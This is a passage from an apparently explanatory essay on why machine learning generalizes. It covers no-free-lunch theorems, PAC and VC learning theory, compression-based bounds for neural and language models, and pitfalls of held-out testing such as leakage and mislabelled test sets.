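After six bad bowls, most people would predict that neither of the other two is tasty. Averaged over the four possibilities for those two bowls, this prediction has an error of 1/2. Predicting that only the reeking bowl is tasty, or that only the odourless one is, gives the same average error.

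The general theorem has the same form. When there are finitely many possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the training data leave out at least one input, any learning algorithm's error on the omitted inputs is exactly 1/2, averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight. This follows by symmetry, because half of the labellings that agree with the training data give an unseen input one label and half give it the other, so any prediction is wrong in half of them. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original versions in the 1990s, which also cover cases where the inputs do not fully determine the label.

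The theorem leaves out inputs that the algorithm has already seen, but the true error includes them because a new case drawn from the population may repeat an old one.

The theorem still applies when some examples are held back for a test. An engineer could train on four kinds of oatmeal, test many candidate models on two more, and keep only those that pass. But if she proposed the candidates at random, the models she keeps still disagree about the last two kinds in every possible way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes this point about statisticians who guess hypotheses and test them. The test helps only if something other than chance produced the candidates.

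The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proves a version of this result for sequences of events in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019). Across the 1,024 possible sequences of ten zeros and ones, any method that predicts each digit as 0 or 1 from the digits before it gets all ten right on exactly one sequence, all ten wrong on exactly one, and five right on 252. For example, suppose a method predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and predicts 1 at the start and after a tie. It gets every digit right on a row of ten ones and every digit wrong on 0101010101. The opposite method gets every digit right on 0101010101.

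### Whether all learning algorithms are equally good

In the 1990s, Wolpert summarized his work by saying that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. One example involves *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. An engineer trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. Wolpert held that neither method has more formal justification, meaning that nobody can prove one is better without making assumptions about the world. He did not claim that they work equally well in practice.

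Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving every labelling equal weight. Suppose the oatmeal had twenty yes/no features, which would make 1,048,576 kinds. Someone who weighted every labelling equally could taste all but one kind, find them all bad, and still have to give even odds on the last. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything from examples, and under that assumption all learning algorithms do equally well. Schurz adds that giving equal weight to all infinite sequences of zeros and ones is not neutral, because it means being certain in advance that zeros and ones will be equally common in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

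Wolpert (2021) answers in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the theorems do not assume a uniform world and are a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms. He also points to another theorem, which averages over all the ways of weighting the possible worlds. If one algorithm beats another under some weightings, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Under some weightings, anti-cross-validation even beats a coin toss and cross-validation loses to one. Anyone who objects that the real world is not uniform must therefore also say how it departs from uniformity and why that suits their own algorithm.

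Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the new average treats all weightings alike, so the old question now applies to the weightings. They also doubt that it means anything to speak of the probability that the universe will produce a given learning problem. Each side is right that the other still has something to justify. Saying that the world is not uniform does not favour any particular algorithm, and saying that algorithms are equivalent on average means little without a reason to care about that average.

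For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well, whatever weights we give to the possible situations. If both are tasty, an algorithm that predicts "neither is tasty" is completely wrong, and one that predicts "both are tasty" is completely right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also cite a textbook version of this result. If the training sample is no larger than half the number of possible inputs, then for every algorithm there is a problem on which its expected true error is at least a quarter, although another algorithm makes no mistakes on it.

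### Justification relative to a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard methods need a *model class* as well as data. A model class is the set of functions a method can select from. In the three-point example, it was the set of all straight lines through zero. The person using the method chooses the class, and that choice expresses their assumptions about the problem.

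*Empirical risk minimisation* means picking the function in the class that makes the fewest training errors. Suppose the class for oatmeal has only two functions, "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty". After six bad bowls, the method picks the second. If either function is right about all eight kinds, it must be that one, and the opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, would choose "every bowl is tasty" and be wrong about both remaining kinds.

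In practice, the class rarely contains a perfect function. But if the i.i.d. assumption holds and there are enough examples for the size of the class, the method very likely finds a model whose true error is close to the lowest in the class, while the opposite method very likely finds one whose true error is close to the highest. That is a good reason to prefer the first method, and it does not require any view about the universe as a whole.

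But the guarantee is relative to the class of models, and a poor class contains only poor models. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with whole numbers from 0 to 18 and arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, like the hours on a clock. The training data pair 4 with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11. One class consists of all functions of the form ax + b, and another of all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 19 × 19 = 361 members, exactly one of which fits all three examples. For the input 0, the fitting function from the first class predicts 0 and the one from the second predicts 9.

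The three examples give no reason to prefer straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues built the second class to fit the data, which looks like cheating, but the two classes are the same size, and each does badly on most data that would suit the other. Low powers of x are not always a safe choice, since they cannot describe a function that stays at 0 up to 9 and then jumps to 10.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the model class leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They also concede that their account fits deep neural networks less well, because the method is harder to separate from the model class in those networks, and nobody has spelled out the assumptions behind the choice.

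### Assumptions about one subject at a time

Knowledge of the subject can provide reasons for choosing a class. The philosopher John Norton holds that no universal rule of induction exists, and that facts about the subject support each inference. The three-point example fits this view because the right prediction depended on whether the numbers described coins or a tank of water.

If Norton is right, Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all inductions. The philosopher Elliott Sober has described this mistake as a fallacy. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but we don't all have the same mother.

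The circle then becomes a regress. We believe the coins weigh the same because of what people have observed about mints, and this inference needs its own assumption. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn think it leads to scepticism, just as the circle did. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests only that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. Critics also doubt that induction can do without general rules. In Okasha's own model of induction, for example, people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is a general rule.

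The local view is useful to someone building a model even if the regress never ends. The claim that nature is uniform is too vague to test, but anyone can weigh a few coins. Similarly, an engineer who wants to rely on last year's mail can ask whether spammers have changed their methods since then.

### Following whatever has worked best

Schurz agrees with Hume that nobody can prove induction reliable. He tries to prove instead that a form of it is the best we can do. Suppose we can consult a weather service, a farmer's rule of thumb and a fortune-teller. *Meta-induction* averages their predictions, weighted by how well each has done so far. Schurz draws on a theorem that meta-induction's success rate matches, in the long run, that of the best method available. This holds for every possible sequence of events, even one in which the fortune-teller is always right. Schurz then observes that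 ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far, so meta-induction currently gives it the most weight. He argues that this is not circular, because the case for meta-induction is a mathematical proof.

Wolpert does not dispute the theorem, but he points out that, averaged over all possible sequences, meta-induction still gets the next digit right only half the time. The two results are compatible because the no-free-lunch theorems compare the average scores of two methods, each calculated separately, whereas Schurz's result compares methods on the same sequence. Wolpert denies that comparing methods on the same sequence gives us a reason to prefer one, at least under standard Bayesian decision theory. He adds that the guarantee is weak for real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

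The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, this one to the second step. The proof supports following meta-induction, which would mean abandoning ordinary induction as soon as another method did sufficiently better. So the proof supports using ordinary induction for the next prediction at most, and only if ordinary induction's lead is so large that its prediction nearly matches that of meta-induction.

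Meta-induction is still a sensible policy for someone with several models to choose from, because it shifts weight towards the ones that are doing well. But its guarantee is only relative to how well those models perform. If every model is right half the time, the guarantee for the mixture is no better than that.

### Whether real problems are simple

A more direct reply to the sceptic is that the problems people face are very unlike randomly labelled oatmeal. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) make this case using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. Almost all sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. For sequences of n bits, there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence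 in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Yet an ordinary zip program usually shrinks the text of a novel to less than half its size. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems we care about share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure well.

This is a good explanation of why machine learning has worked so far, but using it to justify expecting success on the next problem is another induction. In the blog post *Do you believe in induction?*, the computer scientist John Langford writes that success on the last 100 learning problems may give us no information about the next one, although we may believe that it does, and be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection, that explanations of deep learning based on simplicity rest on an assumption made without argument.

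Ebtekar and colleagues prove this point as a theorem, treating each past problem as a training example and its complete solution as the label. By the same count as before, however many problems we have solved, every possible solution to the next one is equally common among the remaining possibilities. Evolution has the same limit. They imagine an infinite population in which every creature computes some function on the numbers from 0 to 18, and all possible functions are equally common. Each day the creatures are tested on a new number, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days all the survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth day only one in nineteen survives, the same fraction as if they had guessed. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

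Their own answer starts from *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving more weight to shorter ones, and eventually learns any pattern that a computer can generate.

But no computer can run it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence it never learns by making each digit 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor then never gives the digit that occurs a probability above one half. But a computer can generate the sequence by following this recipe, so another program can predict it perfectly. Therefore, no program learns every computable pattern.

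What counts as a short program also depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and instead of absolute simplicity they favour programs that are short for someone who already has all the information we have. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. Sterkenburg is more doubtful about Solomonoff's approach in general. He argues that its guarantee comes from giving every candidate some weight, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. The premise that a computer could have generated the data is itself an inductive assumption.

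Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, but its training data alone cannot justify that bias, because algorithms with other biases fit the same data and predict different outcomes for the next case. Part of the justification has to come from elsewhere, and it may come from knowledge of the subject, such as how a mint makes coins, or of how people collected the data. If a polling firm picks names at random from the electoral register, the random selection is a reason to expect the people it asked to resemble the people it didn't. A company that trains a spam filter on whatever mail arrived last year doesn't have that reason to expect future mail to resemble its training data.

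## What learning theory guarantees, and on what conditions

A polling firm that picks names at random can calculate how far its result is likely to be from the truth. *Statistical learning theory* extends this calculation to learned models. Under the i.i.d. assumption, it gives a limit on how far a model's true error is likely to be from its error on the examples. Such limits apply to the error rate over many cases, not to any single prediction.

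### Probably approximately correct

A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if it very likely returns a model that is nearly as good as the best one it can choose from. It is only "approximately" correct because a limited number of examples are not enough to identify the best model exactly, and "probably" correct because the examples may be unrepresentative by chance. The user chooses how much extra error to accept, ε, and how high a chance of an unrepresentative sample to accept, δ.

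In symbols, let R(h) be the true error of a model h, H the model class, and h_S the model that the algorithm returns for training data S. As Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), the algorithm learns H if, for every ε and δ above zero, some number of examples is enough to ensure that

P[ R(h_S) ≤ min R(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

whatever the distribution of cases. The minimum is over all the models in H.

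In the formula, R(h) is a probability over new cases, and the outer P is a probability over the training data one happens to get. Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05 and a hundred teams each collect their own training data. About 95 or more of them should get a model within five percentage points of the best in the class. The others get a worse one without any warning. Sterkenburg adds that the 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws a sample. Concluding that a particular team's model is probably good takes a further step, which statisticians justify in different ways.

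A low rate of error can also hide large differences between cases. If a diagnostic model is wrong about 1% of adults and 11% of children, and one patient in ten is a child, its true error is 2%. A guarantee of "at most 2%" is correct, but it would mislead the parents of a sick child. (Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each case, also guarantees only a rate.)

### One model, chosen in advance

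The easiest model to judge is one that somebody chose before seeing the examples. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of wrong answers among n examples, R̂(h), is likely to be from R(h):

P[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so the margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 for 10,000. If the model gets 80 of 1,000 examples wrong, the engineer can put its true error between 3.7% and 12.3%, using a method whose interval misses the true error for at most 5% of samples.

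The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the margin is the same for a spam filter and for the largest language model. But halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

### Why choosing costs confidence

Training breaks the condition that somebody chose the model in advance, because the learning algorithm chooses a model based on how well it does on the training examples. If one person tosses a fair coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. If a thousand people do it, the chance that at least one gets ten heads by luck is about 62%. In the same way, some models in a large class will do well on the training data by luck.

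The theory therefore requires a stronger condition, *uniform convergence*, in which the training error of every model in the class is close to its true error at the same time. The probability that at least one model's training error differs from its true error by more than the margin is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for each model. With |H| models, this sum is at most δ if each model's probability is at most δ/|H|. Replacing δ with δ/|H| changes the margin to √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

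| Models to choose from | Margin with 1,000 examples | Margin with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |

Because of the logarithm, choosing among a million models only roughly doubles the margin. The result also justifies empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the fewest training errors. That model's true error is at most one margin above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model in the class. The best model's training error is, in turn, at most one margin above its own true error. So the chosen model's true error is at most two margins above the best model's.

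The bound can be useless for neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can be in any of 2^32,000,000 states, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is √(22,200,000/100,000), or about 15. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true error is at most 15 above the training error, which is already certain because no error rate can exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would take about 4.4 billion examples.

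### Measuring flexibility instead of counting

Counting also fails for a class with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure around 1970. In an example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, we want to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a chart, and a model is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. Three mangoes that are not in a row can be good or bad in eight combinations, and for each combination some line separates the good from the bad. With any four mangoes, there is at least one combination that no line can separate. If the four form a square, for example, no line works when the two good ones are at opposite corners.

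The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines on a chart, it is three. The central theorem of the field is that a class has uniform convergence for every possible distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Classes with a smaller VC dimension need fewer examples. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any labels at suitably chosen points.

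The training error is more trustworthy for a less flexible class, but the class may contain no good model. If good mangoes are those of medium softness, every straight line will get many wrong. This is *underfitting*, which shows up as a high training error. A very flexible class contains curves that make no training errors because they loop around individual mangoes, but these curves may do badly on new mangoes. *Structural risk minimisation* balances these dangers by picking the model with the lowest sum of training error and margin. Suppose the best line has a training error of 20% and a margin of 3 points, the best oval 6% and 5 points, and the best wavy curve 0% and 40 points. The rule picks the oval because its sum, 11%, is the lowest.

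Giving up some fit to gain simplicity in this way is a form of *regularisation*. Sterkenburg argues that we can do this without believing that the world is simple, because the guarantee holds for every distribution.

### Networks that memorise random labels

This theory implies that a network with many more parameters than examples is at serious risk of overfitting, yet such networks often predict well. One possible explanation was that training only reaches a small, simple part of the function class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ruled this out experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They assigned a random label to each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and trained standard networks on them with unchanged settings.

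Because the labels were random, the networks could fit them only by memorizing them, and they did. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters got 100% of the random training labels right but only 9.78% of the test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. The same network trained on the true labels also scored 100% in training, but it got 85.75% of the test pictures right. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Networks could fit random labels even when the pictures were random noise.

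A margin that depends only on the model class and the number of examples must be the same whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 points, so a valid margin must be at least about that large and cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. This counts against explanations based on the VC dimension or on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random labels.

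Regularisation did not explain the difference either. Two common techniques raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is useful but leaves most of its success unexplained. The theorems remain true. They give the conditions under which a class has a guarantee for every distribution, and a network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee.

### Fitting the noise and still predicting well

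Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term *benign interpolation* for a perfect fit to the training data that does not ruin predictions.

No classical bound can describe this well. Suppose noise makes even the best possible model wrong in about 10% of cases. A model that matches every training label has zero training error, but its true error is at least about 10%. The gap between the two therefore stays at about 10 percentage points or more however much data we collect, while the classical margin shrinks towards zero.

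Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe the fitted function as the sum of a smooth part and a spiky part. The smooth part follows the real pattern and predicts well. The spikes fit the noisy labels but are so narrow that they barely affect predictions for other cases. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as models grow. It peaks near the size at which a model can only just fit all its training data. Beyond that size, many models fit the data perfectly, and test error depends on which of them the algorithm produces.

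A small example shows how a training algorithm can favor one model over others that fit the data equally well, even though nobody designed it to. Suppose the models have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 0) and label 1. Any model with w₁ = 1 fits, whatever w₂ is. Gradient descent that starts with both parameters at zero raises w₁ to 1 and never moves w₂, because changing w₂ has no effect on the loss. It ends with the smallest parameters that fit. For the new input (0.8, 0.6), the trained model predicts 0.8, while the model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, which fits the training example equally well, predicts 3.8.

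### Whether simplicity is the explanation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is special to neural networks or requires a new theory. A polynomial with powers of x up to 150 behaves the same way if training penalises high powers more than low ones. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson calls this preference for simpler models a *soft inductive bias*. The class of models excludes almost nothing, but the algorithm chooses a complicated model only when simpler ones don't fit the data.

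Wilson also points to an old bound that suits this idea. Before seeing the data, one gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If all the weights are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|, as before. But we can give more weight to models that fit in a small file. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples, a network with a million parameters that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a margin of about 24 points, whereas counting gave a margin 15 times the whole scale. Lotfi and colleagues used such methods in 2022 to prove, with 95% confidence, that a model with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

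This bound also distinguishes the two halves of the random-label experiment. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits to write down, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. A network that reproduces the list from the pictures is a description of it, so the network's file is very unlikely to be much smaller. The margin for 166,000 bits is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for a model that has learned nothing useful.

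Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the newer explanations use "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theory. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of the whole class of functions, so a class of ten extremely complicated functions gets the same margin as a class of ten straight lines. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual models, such as small parameters, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any of these properties to good generalisation in the way the classical theorems link the simplicity of a class to it.

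They answer that the bound for compressed models, which looks like such a theorem, depends on the weights. A file's length depends on the code used to write it, and the bound holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, whether that code gives short files to smooth functions or to wildly irregular ones. The bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, and the theorem does not ensure that.

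The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a network fits its training data and compresses to a short file in a code fixed beforehand, the bound applies without any assumption that the world is simple. Why networks trained on real data so often compress well is a separate question, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the usual answer to it assumes something about the data. That assumption may hold for some subjects and not others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a finding by Damien Teney and colleagues that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits images but is less suitable for data in tables.

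### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) contains the first language-model bounds that rule anything out. These bounds covered only versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to models that people use, with up to 70 billion parameters. They counted each token in the training text as an example, instead of each document, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples. Because neighbouring tokens are not independent, they used a form of the inequality that does not require independence.

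In exchange, they had to accept a narrower conclusion. The bound concerns how well the model would predict the next word if somebody wrote that word afresh after a beginning taken from the training text. For example, if the training text contains "She opened the" followed by "door", the new word might be "window". The bound applies to the average over all the passages in the training text and does not cover new passages.

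"Not empty" is also a low standard here. These bounds limit the model's loss, measured in bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and any bound below that counts as not empty. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2, whose measured loss was 7.37. Guessing evenly among about 29,000 tokens would give a loss of 14.84 bits, and guessing among about 165 would give 7.37, so the proof accounts for very little of what the model can do. Bounds may be more informative for larger models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that become tighter as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion.

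*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the most useful bounds so far, because they apply to a language model's accuracy on whole tasks, which most people care about more than bits. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The bound depends only on the size of the change to the model, because the original model existed before this training. To keep the change small, they first trained a large adjustment freely, then trained a tiny one to imitate it, and finally rounded each number in the tiny one to one of five values.

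They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems for each. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy they measured, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. So the proof shows that the model learned something that carries over to new problems. The guarantee covers average accuracy on new problems from the same source, not whether any one answer is right. It also requires that the original model did not depend on the training problems, which is false if its developers had already trained it on some of them.

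In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) leave the original model uncompressed. They train a second, simpler model for which a good bound exists, and count how often the two models disagree. Whenever the original is wrong, either the simpler model is wrong too or the two disagree. So if the simpler model errs on at most 8% of cases and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 11%. Counting disagreements requires new inputs but no labels. The method gave non-empty bounds for unmodified networks, including a version of GPT-2 that classifies product reviews.

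For someone who only wants to know how accurate a model is, testing it on fresh examples is more direct than these methods. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for the size of the change disappears if the model did not depend on the examples used to judge it, leaving only a term like Hoeffding's. With 4,096 fresh problems, that margin is about 2 percentage points. Bounds from training data are mainly useful for explaining why learning works, and for cases where nobody can spare examples for a test.

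### The assumption that past and future cases come from one distribution

Nearly all of these results rest on the i.i.d. assumption. Raginsky and Recht (2026) argue in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* that nobody can verify it, even in principle. Data can count against it, as when error rates climb from month to month. But we only ever have a finite set of cases, and the assumption is about the unlimited population they supposedly came from. Ten alternating zeros and ones look like they follow a rule, but a fair coin is as likely to produce them as any other sequence of that length.

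They therefore begin without probability. Their bounds compare two actual sets of data, the one used for training and the one the model meets later:

error on the later data ≤ error on the training data + dissimilarity of the two sets.

The model with two parameters shows what dissimilarity can mean. It learned from the input (1, 0) and predicts 0.8 for the new input (0.8, 0.6). If the right answer is 0.8 + 0.6b, its squared error is 0.36b². Raginsky and Recht's theorem gives exactly this error as the product of two factors. The first, 0.6² = 0.36, measures how far the new input departs from the direction the training data covered. The second, b², is how much the sum of the squared parameters must grow for the model to fit both examples.

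An engineer can calculate the first factor as soon as she sees the new input, but the second depends on the right answer, which she does not yet know. She still has to assume that b is small, so Hume's problem remains. But that assumption is a definite claim about particular data, which she can check once she has the answers.

Some of their results concern only the data at hand, so they need no assumption about the future. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes of examples perfectly, and the learning algorithm always picks the boundary with the widest gap. We can test the algorithm by removing one example, retraining on the rest, and predicting the class of the removed one, then repeating this for every example. The number of mistakes is at most (R/d)², where R is the length of the longest input and d is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If R is 1 and d is 0.1,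 the algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes, which is 1% of 10,000 examples. The i.i.d. assumption is needed only to turn this limit into an expected error rate for new examples. Raginsky and Recht acknowledge that the assumption is harder to separate from some other bounds, including PAC-Bayes bounds such as those of Zhu and colleagues.

Kim and Kang go further and call PAC guarantees circular. They argue that a finite record does not imply that the data are i.i.d., so we have to assume it as an axiom, and that this axiom already presupposes the kind of structure the machine is supposed to learn. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to derive the guarantee from the data alone. It is weaker when there is a separate reason to believe the assumption, such as the polling firm's random selection.

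## What a score on held-out data shows

The most direct way to estimate a model's true error is to count its mistakes on held-out data. This doesn't require knowing how the model works or why its learning algorithm prefers one pattern to another. But the examples must come from the cases people care about, their labels must be right, and the examples must stay out of training. People often break one of these conditions without noticing.

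### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 labelled messages and wants a spam filter. She shuffles the messages and splits them into three groups. She fits the parameters on 6,000 messages, the *training set*. She uses another 2,000, the *validation set*, to choose between candidate filters, such as one that looks at fifteen words in each message and one that looks at fifty. She uses the last 2,000, the *test set*, only once, after choosing a filter, to estimate that filter's true error.

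The winner's validation score can't replace a test score, because she picked that filter for doing well on the validation messages. Suppose she compares 100 filters that each have a true error of exactly 10%. If they make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will get only about 8.3% of the validation messages wrong. On the test set, the same filter will get about 10% wrong. If she dislikes that result, adjusts the filter and tests it again, she is using the test set to choose, and the test score also becomes too good.

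With few examples, setting two groups aside is wasteful, so people often use cross-validation. An engineer can divide 1,000 examples into five groups of 200, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been the test group. She then averages the five scores. No model is tested on examples it was trained on. But the average describes five models, each trained on 800 examples. People usually then train a sixth on all 1,000, which leaves no examples to test it on.

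### The rule of three

A model that makes no mistakes in a test can still have a true error above zero. If its true error is p, it gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. If p were above 3/n, then, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. This gives the *rule of three*: after n independent trials without an error, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. A model with 300 clean trials probably errs on less than 1% of cases, and one with 3,000 on less than 0.1%. (Hoeffding's inequality would give only about 2.5% for 3,000, because it makes no use of the fact that there were no errors.)

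Showing that a model errs less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without an error. If a doctor needs a minute to label each case, labeling them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If the model makes one mistake, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million trials.

The trials must also be independent. A video camera records three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so the recording counts as far fewer than three million trials. Pai had to allow for the same problem with twelve images of one airport sign.

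### Leakage

*Leakage* happens when a model's training or test includes information the model would not have in real use. The crudest form is testing a model on the examples it learned from. A subtler form is using all the data to choose the model's inputs before splitting off the test set.

Suppose researchers have 40 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes/no measurements of each that have nothing to do with the illness. At least one measurement will very probably match 31 or more of the 40 diagnoses by luck. If the researchers pick that measurement using all 40 patients and then test it on ten of them chosen at random, they can expect it to be right about 78% of the time. On new patients it will be right half the time. If they had set the ten patients aside before looking for a measurement, they could have expected a test score of about 50% too.

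Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* covered 30 fields and 648 papers at its latest update, in May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and a review of satellite imaging research found problems in all 17 papers it examined.

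The list includes models given inputs they should not have. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure will look excellent if one of its inputs is whether the patient takes blood pressure medicine. The list also includes tests on the wrong population and tests that share patients or near-duplicate images with the training data.

In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the total is a vast underestimate, because people who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample. But a paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion on poor evidence.

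Four papers on predicting civil wars show that leakage can also create a finding. They reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. One team estimated missing values from the training and test data together, so each set carried information about the other. Two more papers reused data filled in this way, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

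### Wrong labels in the test

If some labels in a test set are wrong, a correct answer can count as a mistake. Suppose a model has a true error of 2% on a yes/no task, and somebody has accidentally flipped 5% of the test labels, independently of the model's mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 20 wrong. One of those 20 probably has a flipped label too, so it counts as right, which leaves 19. Of the 980 correct answers, 49 meet a flipped label and count as wrong. The measured error is

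0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068,

or 6.8%, and most of it comes from the labels. Someone who knew the rate of flipped labels could work backwards to the true error: (0.068 − 0.05)/(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.02.

This correction fails if the model makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test. A model that reproduced every flipped label, and was right about everything else, would have a measured error of zero and a true error of 5%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that models tend to reproduce labelling mistakes in real data. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then checked labels by asking five people about each one. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection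 of quick sketches. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong.

On the mislabelled pictures, larger models predicted the wrong label more often than smaller models did, and the corrected label less often. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the models' ranking, because most of the labels were already right. But Northcutt and colleagues estimate that if the share of mislabelled pictures had been six percentage points higher, a small network, ResNet-18, would have scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

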